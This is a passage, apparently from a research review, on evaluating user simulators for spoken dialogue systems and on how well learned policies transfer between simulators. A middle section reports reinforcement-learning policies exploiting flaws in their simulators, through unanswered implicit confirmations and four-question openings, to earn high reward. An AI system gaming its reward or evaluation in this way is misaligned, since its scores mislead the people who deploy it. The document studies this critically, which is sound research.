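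The group suggested two explanations for this last difference. Real callers may be quicker to hang up when a call is going slowly. Or they may be a mixture of a few experts, who finish fast, and many novices, who have long calls full of errors and often fail. A simulator that pools everyone's behaviour would have neither group. Although Pietquin's model had an explicit goal, it did worse than the simpler Levin model at completing bookings, perhaps because the goal was too rigid.

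The group concluded that simple statistics were still enough to tell simulated dialogues from real ones. However, some of the differences may have come from the dialogue manager rather than the simulators. None of the four original dialogue managers was available, so the group wrote a new one to resemble their average. It drew a random confidence score for each user act, so its decision to accept, confirm or reject an answer did not depend on whether the answer was right. This could easily change how long a booking takes. Schatzmann and colleagues say in their 2006 survey that such a comparison should use the same policy as the recordings.

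In *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, Ai and Litman (2008) examined whether people can tell simulated students from real ones. They had 30 college students read 180 dialogues between a computer physics tutor and a student. A quarter of the dialogues involved real students. In the rest, one of three simulators picked its answers from those that real students had given. The first picked at random, regardless of the tutor's question. The second answered each question correctly as often as real students did, and the third also took into account whether the simulated student had got the last similar question right.

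Two judges rated each dialogue, and they barely agreed on which students were human (kappa = 0.022, where 0 means agreement no better than chance). Of the ratings, 39.4% were correct and 29% were "cannot tell". When judges did choose, they were right about 55% of the time. They rated the real students as human 48.9% of the time, the two better simulators 43.3% and 41.1%, and the random simulator 20.0%. Only the random simulator differed significantly from the others.

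These judges read dialogues one at a time, while the 2005 statistics describe whole collections. A reader of single transcripts cannot notice that simulated callers all behave alike if each one behaves plausibly. The judges may also have had little evidence to judge by, since some complained that the dialogues were short or that the students answered in one or two words.

Ai and Litman also tried to predict the judges' ratings from six automatic measures, such as the number of turns and of words per turn. The predictions explained only 8% to 17% of the variation in ratings. A program that learned to rank dialogues did better. It put the real students and the three simulators in the same order as the judges did, even when trained without data from one of the four. With so few simulators, one of them obviously bad, this is modest evidence that automatic measures can substitute for human judges.

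### When the ranking depends on the measure

In a 2006 study, Georgila and colleagues compared nine simulators on 1,683 Communicator dialogues, fitting them to one half and testing on the other, then swapping the halves. The simulators were four ordinary n-grams, four "advanced" n-grams with flags for confirmed slots, and the feature-based simulator. The feature-based simulator had the best expected accuracy and the lowest perplexity, but the longer n-grams had the best expected precision and recall. So the feature-based simulator was better at predicting the whole combination of parts in a caller's turn, though the longer n-grams were better at predicting the individual parts.

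Perplexity and expected accuracy also sometimes conflicted. The flags that improved the expected accuracy of bigrams and trigrams worsened the perplexity of every n-gram. The group's explanation is that perplexity is affected much more when a model gives a very low probability to something a caller did, which happens more often when the data is split by flags.

The group then ran each simulator for 1,000 dialogues against a learned policy. The feature-based simulator got the highest task score, and each advanced n-gram beat its ordinary counterpart. The group took this as evidence that accuracy and perplexity are the more informative measures. But a high task score means that the simulated callers filled and confirmed many slots quickly, which makes them easy to serve but doesn't make them more like real callers.

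*Human-Computer Dialogue Simulation Using Hidden Markov Models*, by Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues (2005), reports a similar disagreement between measures. Their program generated both sides of the conversation, and the comparison covered the system's turns. As a benchmark, they compared two sets of real dialogues with each other. By F-score, the simulated dialogues were about as close to the real ones as the two real sets were to each other, but by a measure based on KL divergence, they were considerably further away.

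The clearest case is a 2010 test by Keizer and colleagues with 175 held-out dialogues, containing 1,457 user turns. They compared four versions of the same agenda-based simulator, which differed only in the probabilities at its random decision points. The uniform version gave every option an equal chance, the hand-set version used the designers' guesses, and the trained version used probabilities estimated from recordings. The deterministic version always took the most probable option according to those estimates. The last two columns show divergences averaged over both directions. One column covers only act types, such as "inform" or "request", and the other also includes slots and values.

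| Version | F-score (%) | Log-likelihood per matched turn | Divergence, act types | Divergence, full acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.9 | −3.28 | 2.18 | 2.95 |
| Hand-set | 40.2 | −2.19 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Trained | 39.9 | −2.12 | 0.15 | 1.42 |
| Deterministic | 47.4 | −∞ | 0.84 | 2.41 |

The deterministic version has the best F-score, but its divergence is worse than that of the hand-set version, which used the designers' guesses. The trained and hand-set versions have nearly the same F-score, although training on real data reduced the divergence over act types by nearly three quarters. A designer relying on the F-score would have picked the deterministic version for training, but the policy that the group trained on it did significantly worse on the other versions.

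The log-likelihoods are less informative than they look because they cover only 36% of the test turns. They come from sequence-based matching, which stops at the first turn in a dialogue that the simulator cannot reproduce. Turn-based matching, which continues past such turns, reproduced 59%. The simulator's rules could not produce the other 41%, so including those turns would give every version a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The divergences also lack a benchmark. Two sets of real dialogues would differ a little by chance, and without knowing how much, it is hard to say whether 0.15 is nearly perfect or just better than 0.56.

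### Comparing scores instead of acts

Williams started from a different idea of what a simulator is for. It should predict how well a system will perform with a given population of users, and realism matters only as far as it helps with that. The designer writes a function that turns each dialogue into a score. For the telephone service, connecting the caller to the right person earned 20 points and connecting them to the wrong one cost 20. Each system turn cost one point, and there were further penalties if either side hung up early. The test then compares the distribution of scores in real calls with the distribution in simulated ones, using the normalised Cramér–von Mises divergence:

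D = α √( Σ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))² ), with α = √( 12N₀ / (4N₀² − 1) )

The sum runs over the N₀ real calls, and xᵢ is the score of call i. F₀(xᵢ) and F₁(xᵢ) are the shares of real and simulated calls, respectively, with a lower score, with ties counting half. If 30% of real calls and 50% of simulated calls score below 10, a real call with a score of 10 contributes 0.2² to the sum. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. Unlike KL divergence, the method doesn't require estimating the probability of each score, which is useful when there are only 50 or 100 real calls.

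Williams had 468 calls from 40 people who were using the service for their own purposes. He kept 148 for testing, all from callers not in the training set. He combined two simulated callers with two speech recognisers. One caller was patient and always answered as asked, while the other responded in the proportions found in the training calls. One recogniser was perfect, and the other made errors at the recorded rate. Each combination ran for 1,000 dialogues.

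The patient simulated caller with perfect recognition had a divergence of 0.36 from the test calls. Adding only recognition errors reduced it to 0.20, making only the caller realistic reduced it to 0.21, and making both changes reduced it to 0.067. The real training calls had a divergence of 0.098 from the test calls, so by this measure the best simulation was at least as close to the test calls as other real calls were. The error model improved the fit about as much as the realistic caller did, which is easy to overlook when comparing only user acts.

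Williams also estimated how far apart two simulators' scores must be to rank them reliably, using artificial score distributions whose true order was known. With 1,000 simulated dialogues per simulator and 100 real ones, a difference of 0.09 was enough to rank two simulators correctly at least 95% of the time. With 50 real dialogues, the difference had to be 0.12. The best and worst simulations in the study therefore clearly differ from the two in the middle, but those two, which scored 0.20 and 0.21, can't be distinguished from each other.

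Very different calls can get the same score. Under Williams's scoring, a call in which the caller gives up after 17 system turns scores −22, and so does one in which the system connects the caller to the wrong person after two. Williams responds that the scoring function contains everything the designer cares about, so such calls are equally bad by definition. This is reasonable for predicting a system's overall performance, but more worrying for training a policy, because the policy has to learn which action led to the bad result.

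Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, checked 13 kinds of measure against eight requirements, such as ranking simulators by a single number and recognising consistent sequences of acts. None met all eight. They considered the two best to be the Cramér–von Mises divergence and SUPER, which Rieser and Lemon proposed in 2006. For each possible act in each context, SUPER subtracts a point if the simulator performs the act but no real user did, or if real users performed it but the simulator never does. It adds a point when the real and simulated probabilities are very close, and subtracts their difference when they are far apart.

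### Old recordings and new policies

All of these comparisons depend on conversations with a system that already exists. For log-likelihood, the dependence is visible in the formula. Given enough recordings, the average per turn approaches

Σ d(h) Σ p(u | h) log₂ q(u | h)

where d(h) is how often the recorded system's policy led to history h, p describes real callers and q the simulator. If the old policy never led to a certain history, d(h) is zero and the simulator's behaviour there has no effect on the result. Turn-by-turn precision and recall have the same blind spot. Comparisons of whole dialogues have it too, because a fair comparison requires the simulator to talk to the policy that produced the recordings.

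Suppose the recorded system asked for only one slot at a time. A simulator that answers every question in a system turn and one that answers only the last question would behave identically on these recordings, so they would score the same on every measure. If a new policy asks for four slots at once, the first simulator gives four answers and the second gives one. The recordings contain no evidence about which behaves more like a real user.

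People may also respond differently to the same question when the system's policy changes. Pietquin and Hastie argue that callers adjust their behaviour to get what they want from a system, and that simulators fitted to recordings of one fixed policy cannot do this. Reinforcement learning changes the policy continually, so the simulator is soon responding to a system unlike the one in the recordings.

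Williams conceded that, strictly speaking, a good divergence supports no claim about a new system, but expected that a simulator that predicts one system better will usually predict another better too. This is plausible for small changes, such as confirming a little more often, but much less plausible for a policy that does something no recorded system did. The direct way to find out is to try the learned policy on real users, but Pietquin and Hastie point out that the simulator was supposed to make this unnecessary.

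Schatzmann and others proposed one way round this in 2005. Researchers train a policy on the simulator and then measure how closely the system's actions in each recorded dialogue match that policy. If the simulator is good, the dialogues that match most closely should also be the most successful. This uses only existing recordings, but some of them must resemble the new policy's behaviour. If the policy opens by asking for four slots at once and no recorded system did, none of the recordings will show how callers respond to that opening.

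## How learned policies exploited their simulators

Researchers can't tell from old recordings how callers would respond to a policy that does something new, but they can examine what the policy has learned to do and test it on a simulator it wasn't trained on. Schatzmann and colleagues did both in their 2005 flight-booking study and found two learned behaviors that succeeded because of flaws in the simulators.

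### A high score at home

The group fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators to recorded calls to four Communicator systems, built by AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University and SRI, and trained one policy on each simulator. The training reward was 20 points for finishing the task, minus one for each system action. Finishing part of the task earned nothing, because the group did not want the reward to give the policy hints about how to finish the rest.

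For testing, the group used a score with partial credit. It gave 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and again subtracted one point for each system action, so a perfect call would score just under 200. The group scored 643 recorded calls the same way, after leaving out trips with several legs. It stopped scoring each call at the first flight offer so that time spent on hotels and rental cars would not count against the hand-written policies.

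The bigram-trained policy averaged 129.9 points over 100 simulated calls on its own simulator, and the other two learned policies scored even higher on theirs. The best hand-written policy, BBN's, had averaged 108.2 with real callers. By the usual standard of the time, all three learned policies had beaten the hand-written ones.

The estimates in the Q-tables were consistent with this. The best opening action had a Q-value of 4.64 for the bigram policy, 7.43 for the Levin policy and 9.01 for the Pietquin policy. With this reward and a discount factor of 0.9, a call that is certain to succeed in five system actions is worth 9.03, and one that is certain to succeed in eight is worth 3.87. The Q-values only estimate the reward each policy would get with the simulator it was trained on.

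The group then ran every policy on every simulator. On the Pietquin simulator, the bigram-trained policy averaged 62.9 points, less than half its score on the bigram simulator and 45 points below BBN's. All three policies scored about the same on the bigram simulator, so testing on that simulator alone would not have revealed the bigram-trained policy's weakness.

Some of the failed calls must have been very long. The group reports an average score of 62.9 ± 14.3. If 14.3 is a standard error, as the second figure is for the other scores, the standard deviation across the 100 calls was about 143. No call can score above 200, so a spread that wide requires at least one call to have scored below −80, which takes more than 80 system actions.

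### Confirmations that get no answer

The group read through the bigram policy to find out what had gone wrong. In many states, the policy implicitly confirmed the slots it knew and did nothing else. For example, the system would say "You're flying to Boston" and wait.

Designers normally attach an implicit confirmation to a question, so when callers in the recordings spoke after such a turn, they were presumably often answering the question. The bigram simulator bases each response on a single system act, so it captures only that callers tend to speak after an implicit confirmation. It cannot represent that they may say nothing when no question is attached. The Levin and Pietquin simulators were much less likely to reply to an implicit confirmation, especially when the value was right and the caller had nothing to correct.

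Silence prolongs a dialogue under a policy of this kind, which assigns one action to each state. If the caller says nothing, the state stays the same, so the system repeats itself. If the caller replies with probability p at each attempt, the first reply comes at attempt k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, and the expected wait is 1/p turns. This is 1.1 turns when p is 0.9 and ten when p is 0.1.

Some invented numbers show how the habit could arise in training. Suppose one slot still needs confirming, and any reply will confirm it. The system can then hang up and collect 20 points minus one for the action. The return V from trying until a reply comes satisfies

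V = −1 + 0.9 [19p + (1 − p)V], so V = (17.1p − 1) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

The table compares a lenient simulator, which nearly always replies to a bare implicit confirmation, with a strict one, which rarely does. The two reply to explicit confirmations equally often.

| Simulator | System act | Chance of a reply | Expected wait (turns) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Bare implicit confirmation | 0.90 | 1.1 | 15.8 |
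| Lenient | Explicit confirmation | 0.85 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Strict | Bare implicit confirmation | 0.10 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Strict | Explicit confirmation | 0.85 | 1.2 | 15.6 |

The bare implicit confirmation scores less than 0.2 points higher than the alternative on the lenient simulator, but nearly 12 points lower on the strict one. Once the Q-values have settled, the policy takes the higher-valued action every time, however small the difference. A simulator error therefore only has to put the worse action slightly ahead for the policy to choose it consistently.

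The cross-model evaluation exposed this reliance on bare implicit confirmations because the simulators modeled callers' responses to them differently. Testing policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators against the bigram simulator could not expose it, because those policies did not depend on bare implicit confirmations and the bigram simulator also replied to the acts they did depend on.

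### Four questions at once

All three learned policies also opened by requesting all four slots. On average across states, they requested more than 90% of the slots that were still unknown, while the four hand-written policies requested between 24% and 43%.

No simulator penalised long lists of questions. If a simulated user answers each question with probability q, however many are asked at once, a turn with k questions fills kq slots on average but loses only one point whatever k is. The best policy is therefore to ask for every missing slot in each turn, whatever the value of q. With q at 0.7, this policy fills all four slots in about 2.2 turns, compared with about 5.7 when the system asks for one slot at a time.

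The cross-model evaluation could not expose this habit because all three simulators shared the flaw behind it. When the Pietquin-trained policy asked four questions at once, the Levin simulator cooperated in the same way as the Pietquin simulator. The Levin and Pietquin policies' good scores on each other's simulators are therefore not evidence that this opening is a good one. The group noticed the habit only by comparing the policies' first actions with those human designers had chosen.

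The group did not test any of the policies on people, so its objections to this opening are predictions. It expected so many questions to lower recognition accuracy, cause more misunderstandings and make callers more likely to hang up. It also assumed that the high scores came at least partly from overly cooperative simulated callers.

Making the simulated callers slightly more reluctant to answer might not have stopped the policy from asking several questions at once. In the example above, if callers who heard four questions answered each one only 20% of the time, the opening turn would still fill 0.8 slots on average, compared with 0.7 for a single question. Training that penalizes each turn would still tend to favor four questions, unless long lists of questions also led to hang-ups or wrong values. Real callers may also cope better than the group feared, since an opening like "How may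 I help you?" lets them choose how much to say.

### A check against recorded calls

The group also used the recordings to check whether calls that matched a learned policy more closely had gone better. For each system action in a call, it ranked the possible actions in that state by the policy's Q-values. The action taken scored 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average over the call measured how closely the system's behaviour matched the policy.

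Over the 643 calls, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. These correlations are weak. Similarity to the Pietquin policy accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, and similarity to the bigram policy for less than 3%. On the 132 calls to Carnegie Mellon's system, the correlation for the Pietquin policy was much higher, at 0.58. The group also tried two other definitions of similarity. All the correlations were positive, and the Pietquin policy always had the highest.

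Schatzmann and colleagues reported that the bigram policy's correlation was not statistically significant, and read this as a sign that the policy was poor. They gave 0.195 as the threshold for 95% confidence. The threshold depends on the number of calls n:

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²), where t is about 1.96 for a large sample

For 643 calls, this gives a threshold of 0.077. A threshold of 0.195 is for a sample of about 100, the largest size in many printed tables of critical values. With 643 independent calls and no true relationship, a correlation as large as 0.16 would occur less than once in 10,000 samples.

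The calls were not fully independent, since 97 people made all of them and calls by the same person tend to be alike. But a correlation of 0.16 would fall short of significance only if the 643 calls were equivalent to about 150 independent ones or fewer, and the group does not mention correcting for this. With the stated sample size, the correlations are significant for all three policies, including the one that failed on the Pietquin simulator. The order of the correlations still favours the Pietquin policy, though the differences between adjacent values are small enough to be due to chance.

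The Pietquin policy had the highest correlation, but it opened with four questions, which the group considered an exploit and which no recorded system had tried. This counts against the group's suggestion that the method could at least confirm that a policy was not merely exploiting the simulator's shortcomings.

Chance differences in speech recognition accuracy between calls could also produce a positive correlation. When the recogniser makes errors, the system has to go back over slots it had already filled, which lowers the score. Such calls would also tend to look less similar to any of the learned policies, which could never ask again for a filled slot because the group had blocked that action.

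### Do policies transfer in only one direction?

The study's most hopeful conclusion was that a policy trained on a good simulator still does well on a poor one, but not the reverse. If this holds generally, researchers could build the best simulator they can and worry less about its remaining faults. But the evidence came from three simulators, one task and one set of recordings, and two of the simulators were related, since Pietquin built his by extending Levin's.

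In *Learning More Effective Dialogue Strategies Using Limited Dialogue Move Features*, Frampton and Lemon (2006) trained flight-booking policies for 50,000 dialogues on a 4-gram simulator and tested them on a 5-gram one, then did the reverse. Their reward gave 100 points for querying the database with all four slots confirmed and subtracted five for each system turn. The best possible score was 85.

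Their best policies also used the last user act and the last system act. The policy trained on the 4-gram simulator averaged 54.9 when tested on the 5-gram simulator, and the policy trained on the 5-gram simulator averaged 56.24 on the 4-gram. The difference is worth about a quarter of a turn. Frampton and Lemon explained that the 4-gram simulator gave and confirmed values a little more readily, so any policy would have scored higher on it. The difference also fits the 2005 claim, if a longer history makes a simulator better, but their explanation is simpler.

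Deciding between these explanations would require each policy's test score on its own simulator, which the paper does not give. Frampton's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Using Dialogue Acts in dialogue strategy learning*, adds a three-slot version of the task. Policies trained on the 5-gram simulator again scored higher, by eight points for the simplest policy, which had access only to the status of the slots. The thesis does not report these policies' test scores on their own simulators either. The two simulators also learned from the same recordings and differ by a single step of history, so most of their responses should be alike, and it is unsurprising that policies transferred between them.

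Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network policies on three simulators in *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building text dialogue systems. This is a better test because the simulators differ much more. ABUS is an agenda-based simulator with hand-written rules. TUS chooses user acts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. GenTUS, a later design by mostly the same researchers, also produces the wording. The table shows the share of simulated dialogues that succeeded by a strict measure, with each policy named after the simulator it was trained on.

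| Test simulator | ABUS policy | TUS policy | GenTUS policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| TUS | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| GenTUS | 56% | 59% | 63% |

The policy trained on ABUS succeeds 93% of the time with ABUS but 56% with GenTUS. GenTUS is a harder simulator, since even the policy trained on it succeeds only 63% of the time there, and this accounts for 30 of the 37 points. Comparing policies across a row is fairer than comparing one policy's results down a column, because every policy in a row faces the same simulated users.

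By that comparison, the ABUS policy does eight points worse on TUS than the policy trained there, and seven points worse on GenTUS. The GenTUS policy does four points worse on ABUS than the ABUS policy, but seven points better on TUS than TUS's own policy. The results are somewhat asymmetric, though far less severe than the failure of 2005. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gap of a few points could easily come from variation between training runs.

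Harder simulators did not consistently produce policies that transferred better. In the 2005 results, the policy that transferred worst came from the bigram simulator, which was the hardest to score well on. In *ConvLab-3*, the policy that transferred worst came from the easiest simulator. A better predictor may be whether a policy relies on acts that only its own simulator rewards. No people took part in either comparison, so neither shows that the simulator with the most transferable policy is also the most like real people.

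### Paek's criticism and the replies

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006), a researcher at Microsoft, used the 2005 results to argue more broadly about whether companies could deploy learned policies. He wrote that testing a policy on the simulator that trained it was "essentially cheating". He also repeated the claim that policies trained on good simulators transferred to poor ones, and presented this as fortunate, although the claim rested on the 2005 study alone.

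Besides objecting to the choice of test simulator, Paek argued that a high total reward in simulation does not guarantee that real users will be pleased, particularly since designers set the reward by intuition and small changes to it can alter the whole policy. Paek also noted that no one had shown that planning for the whole dialogue worked better than choosing the best immediate action, which might cope better when a user suddenly becomes frustrated. Paek recommended trials with real users alongside simulations, but observed that researchers often lacked the time and money for them.

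He also thought comparisons with hand-written policies were unfair, because their designers had not been trying to maximise the same reward. For example, if a hand-written system accepts an answer whenever the recogniser's confidence exceeds some threshold, researchers should tune that threshold to maximise the reward before comparing the system with a learned one.

In the Communicator comparisons, half of the 200 available points were for confirming slots, which the designers had no particular reason to make their systems do every time. Frampton and Lemon scored 1,242 recorded dialogues this way and got an average of 115.26. The hand-written policies lost about 15 points for unfilled slots, 36 for unconfirmed slots and 33 for length. The best learned policies scored about 191, which is 65.9% higher, but they had trained on a reward that made confirmation compulsory. They were also tested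 on simulated callers, while the hand-written policies had dealt with people. In his thesis, Frampton advised treating this comparison with caution.

Paek also argued that strange behavior is harder to correct in a learned policy than in a hand-written system, where a developer can change the rule that caused it. In a learned policy, each action depends on the reward, the state variables and everything that may happen later in the call, so correcting one action may mean changing several of these and retraining. Developers can override the action by hand, but the policy is then no longer optimal for its data. Paek thought this might not matter much if they only wanted a first draft. Losing that optimality matters even less when the policy was optimal only for a faulty simulator.

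Paek called reinforcement learning the best hope for automating dialogue management, and said that even developers who did not use a learned policy could get ideas from it. But he thought the method was probably not ready for deployment.

Researchers mostly replied indirectly, and they partly conceded the main point. Lemon and Pietquin (2007), in *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, called it an open question whether performance in simulation indicates performance with real users, but cited one early trial with people. Frampton and Lemon had already begun using different simulators for training and testing. Some researchers replied with experiments. Frampton tested policies on 11 people, and Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of a hierarchical reinforcement learning spoken dialogue system*, tested theirs on 32.

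Frampton wrote in 2008 that nobody had yet learned a complete policy on a realistic simulator fitted to real users' data and then shown that it worked well with real users. In their 2009 survey, Frampton and Lemon tabulated ten lines of research on learned policies. Four had included tests with real users. Three of those four had learned the policy from recorded dialogues rather than from a simulator, and the fourth was Frampton's own work.

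### How often did policies exploit their simulators?

The two clear cases of exploitation, the bare implicit confirmations and the four-question openings, both come from the same 2005 study. The literature may well contain others. A few more findings could also be exploitation, but each has another possible explanation.

The system could apparently never fill a particular slot for some Communicator callers, for instance because the recogniser could not cope with their accent. Frampton found that the n-gram simulators never reproduced this, because their short history soon excludes earlier failures. Each new attempt then has a fresh chance p of success, so the simulated user needs 1/p attempts on average. For a real caller whose city the recogniser cannot recognise, p is zero and repeating the question will not fill the slot.

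In the simulated tests, Frampton's policies filled and confirmed every slot in every call, while the recorded systems had filled about 85% and confirmed about 63%. Frampton had hoped to train a policy that would eventually give up on a slot the system could not recognise and search with the others, but the policy could not learn this from the simulators. He describes this as a limitation of the simulators. A policy would be exploiting that limitation if it kept asking real callers for something the system could not recognise.

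The policies also behave oddly in some of his sample dialogues, where the simulated caller gives both the departure city and the destination in the first answer. All three policies then confirm the departure city and, in the same question, ask for the destination again. This is like answering a request to fly from Boston to Miami with "From Boston to where?" The system could instead have confirmed the destination while asking for the date, without necessarily taking more turns. A real caller might well repeat the destination, so the question may work with people too. But it is likely to annoy them, and neither the reward nor the simulator includes annoyance.

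In a third case, a policy that seemed to exploit its reward probably just hadn't finished learning. In an earlier experiment with a simulator whose probabilities he had set by hand, Frampton tried a reward that gave partial credit for searching before all four slots were ready. The policy learned to search early in many states, but after 100,000 training dialogues it averaged only 248 points, while a policy trained on an all-or-nothing reward averaged 374 by the same partial-credit measure. A policy that was exploiting the partial-credit reward would have scored higher on it.

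Designers sometimes prevented exploits without saying so. After an optional open question at the start, the systems in Frampton and Lemon's 2006 study could ask for only one slot per turn, and they could implicitly confirm a slot only while asking for another. These rules made both of the habits found in 2005 impossible. The learned policies used implicit confirmation wherever they could, but always with a question attached. Because the permitted actions excluded both habits, their absence is not evidence about the n-gram simulators.

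Other cases have a suspicious score but no description of the behaviour behind it. For example, the policy Keizer and colleagues trained on the deterministic simulator did significantly worse on the other versions. It may have exploited predictable answers, or it may only have never learned how to handle less common ones.

A general rate of exploitation can't be calculated from this evidence, because researchers usually reported average rewards and success rates and seldom described what their policies did turn by turn. For the same reason, the lack of a reported exploit is only weak evidence that a policy had none. As late as 2022, Zhu and colleagues presented their toolkit as the first to report, alongside success rates, how many dialogue acts a policy performs per turn and how often it uses each kind. They included the number of acts because simulated users can handle amounts of information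 that would overload people, and the mix of acts because it may reveal that a policy is exploiting an imperfect simulator.

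## Varied behaviour, uncooperative users and speech errors in training

A user simulator always has flaws, but its designers can choose how much its behaviour varies, how cooperative its simulated users are and how often the system misrecognises their speech. Several groups varied these settings to find out which ones produce policies that also work outside the simulator they were trained on. They nearly always tested this with another simulator, so most of their results concern transfer between simulated conditions.

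### Varied behaviour

In 2010, Keizer and colleagues trained four policies on versions of their agenda-based simulator that differed only in the probabilities at its decision points, which let them study varied user behaviour almost in isolation. They trained one policy on the version with hand-set probabilities and one on the deterministic version, which always takes the most probable option. They trained the other two on versions with probabilities estimated from recordings, each from a different half of the data (358 dialogues). They then tested the policies on the different versions, running 3,000 dialogues at each of 11 simulated error rates from 0 to 50%.

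The policy trained with hand-set probabilities beat the others on its own simulator, and the two trained with estimated probabilities beat the others on both of theirs. The policy trained on the deterministic simulator was only competitive with the other three on that simulator, and it did significantly worse on the more varied ones. This makes exploitation a less likely cause, since a policy that relied on predictable answers should have beaten the others when the answers were predictable. The results better fit the group's own explanation, that the varied callers did things the policy had never met in training.

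The group also calculated how much reward each policy lost on simulators it had not been trained with. For each simulator, they subtracted the policy's reward from that of the policy trained on that simulator, then averaged the differences over three simulators. The policy trained with estimated probabilities lost less than the deterministic one, but about as much as the one trained with hand-set probabilities. Fitting the simulator to recordings had brought its mix of acts much closer to that of real callers, but it made the policy no more robust in simulation. Having some variety seems to have mattered more than getting the proportions right. But all the versions shared one set of rules, so none could test a policy on the many real responses that those rules cannot produce. Keizer and colleagues thought the policies trained with estimated probabilities would probably do better with real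 users, but wrote that only a trial could show this.

*The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) gives a second result in favour of variety. They compared a hand-written agenda-based simulator, whose rules were largely deterministic, with a statistical one fitted to 160 recorded dialogues. Policies trained on either simulator without recognition errors got worse quickly when errors appeared in testing. The policy trained on the statistical simulator got worse more slowly, even when they tested both policies on the hand-written simulator. Schatzmann and Young attribute this to the more varied behaviour in its training. That is plausible, but the simulators also differed in other ways.

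Ai, Tetreault and Litman (2007), in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, tested whether making a simulator more random than real users could improve it further. They used a spoken physics tutor. After each answer, the policy chose between strong feedback, which tells the student whether the answer is right, and weak feedback, which makes no comment or is slightly negative ("well..."). The goal was for students to sound certain in as many answers as possible.

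The group built three simulated students from 130 dialogues with 26 real ones. The realistic student's answers were correct or incorrect, and certain or uncertain, as often as real students' answers had been after the same question and feedback. The restricted random student chose among the four combinations of correctness and certainty with equal probability. The fully random student answered each question with a random recorded answer, so about 90% of its answers were wrong. Each simulator produced 40,000 training dialogues. The group then tested all the policies on the realistic student, in 500 dialogues each. They counted the dialogues in which certainty exceeded the original tutor's median, a measure on which that tutor would score 250. They also measured average certainty, which was 35.21% for the original tutor.

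The table gives the results for policies trained to maximise the first measure. The "basic" policies had access only to how correct the student's answers were, while the "extended" policies also had access to how certain the latest answer was.

| Training simulator | Above median, basic | Average certainty, basic | Above median, extended | Average certainty, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 222 | 36.30% | 217 | 37.63% |
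| Fully random | 192 | 36.30% | 211 | 38.57% |
| Restricted random | 390 | 46.11% | 368 | 37.27% |

The restricted random student produced by far the best policies on the first measure. Ai and colleagues think the realistic student did worse because of gaps in the recordings. Of the possible states, 25.8% never occurred in the recordings, so the realistic student seldom led the tutor to them and the policy learned little about what to do there. Of the states that came up often in testing, 76.3% had also come up often in training with the restricted random student, compared with 70.1% for the realistic student and 65.2% for the fully random one. The fully random student mostly explored states that followed long sequences of wrong answers, which the test seldom reached.

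The finding may not generalise, because the policy could not explore by taking random actions. The original hand-written tutor generated the training dialogues, and its actions depended largely on the student's performance, so only the simulated student's behaviour could lead to new situations. The restricted random student also sounds certain half the time whatever feedback it has just received, so its responses give no direct information about which feedback makes students more certain, which is what the policy was meant to learn. Better coverage may explain why the policy's estimates were stable, but it doesn't explain why they would be accurate.

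The other figures are odd too. The policies trained on the realistic student put fewer dialogues above the median than the original tutor did, even on the simulator used to train them, so something other than a lack of randomness may have gone wrong. The extended policy trained on the restricted random student put 368 dialogues above the median, but its average certainty was no higher than that of the competing policies. It may have moved many dialogues just past the median. Ai and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to test the policies on other simulators and on people.

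### Cooperation and noise

Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, varied the simulated callers' cooperativeness and the noise together. Their system had to fill three slots, and each policy trained for about 8,000 dialogues. The cooperative caller responded to each system act in the proportions found in the Communicator recordings. The uncooperative caller chose among all possible acts with equal probability, so it was as likely to stay silent as to answer. Lemon and Liu intended it to mark one end of the range, not to be realistic.

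The reward, which follows Rieser and Lemon (2007), in *Learning dialogue strategies for interactive database search*, was

reward = completion value − turn penalty × dialogue length

The completion value is the percentage chance that the results the system presents include what the caller wants. In low noise, a confirmed slot is certain to be right, and a filled but unconfirmed slot has an 80% chance of being right. If errors in different slots are independent, three unconfirmed slots score 0.8³ × 100 = 51.2 points and three confirmed slots score 100. Lemon and Liu do not give the probabilities for high noise. With no turn penalty, the policy trained with cooperative callers in high noise averaged 85.70 points, about what three confirmed slots would score if each had a 95% chance of being right.

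The noise setting changes how much a filled or confirmed slot is worth at the end of the dialogue, but it does not put wrong values into the conversation for the caller to notice and correct.

For the transfer tests, the turn penalty was 5. Lemon and Liu ran each policy for 1,000 dialogues in each condition and got these average rewards:

| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
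|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | 50.08 | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | 39.37 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | 14.40 | 8.93 | 10.22 |
| Average | 39.24 | 41.76 | 30.62 | 32.36 |

The policy trained with cooperative callers in high noise had the best average, and it did better than the low-noise policy even in low noise. When both policies were trained with the same type of caller, the high-noise policy did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Lemon and Liu concluded that designers who don't know how noisy real conditions will be should train for high noise.

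If a policy trained in high noise beats one trained in low noise when both are tested in low noise, the low-noise training had not found the best policy, because all the policies choose from the same actions in the same states. The difference is only 1.06 points, about a fifth of a turn. It is statistically significant, but the test covers only chance variation among the 1,000 test dialogues, not variation between training runs. A second low-noise policy, trained from a different random start, might have closed the gap. The advantage of high-noise training is more convincing with uncooperative callers, where it added about four points to the scores of policies trained with cooperative callers.

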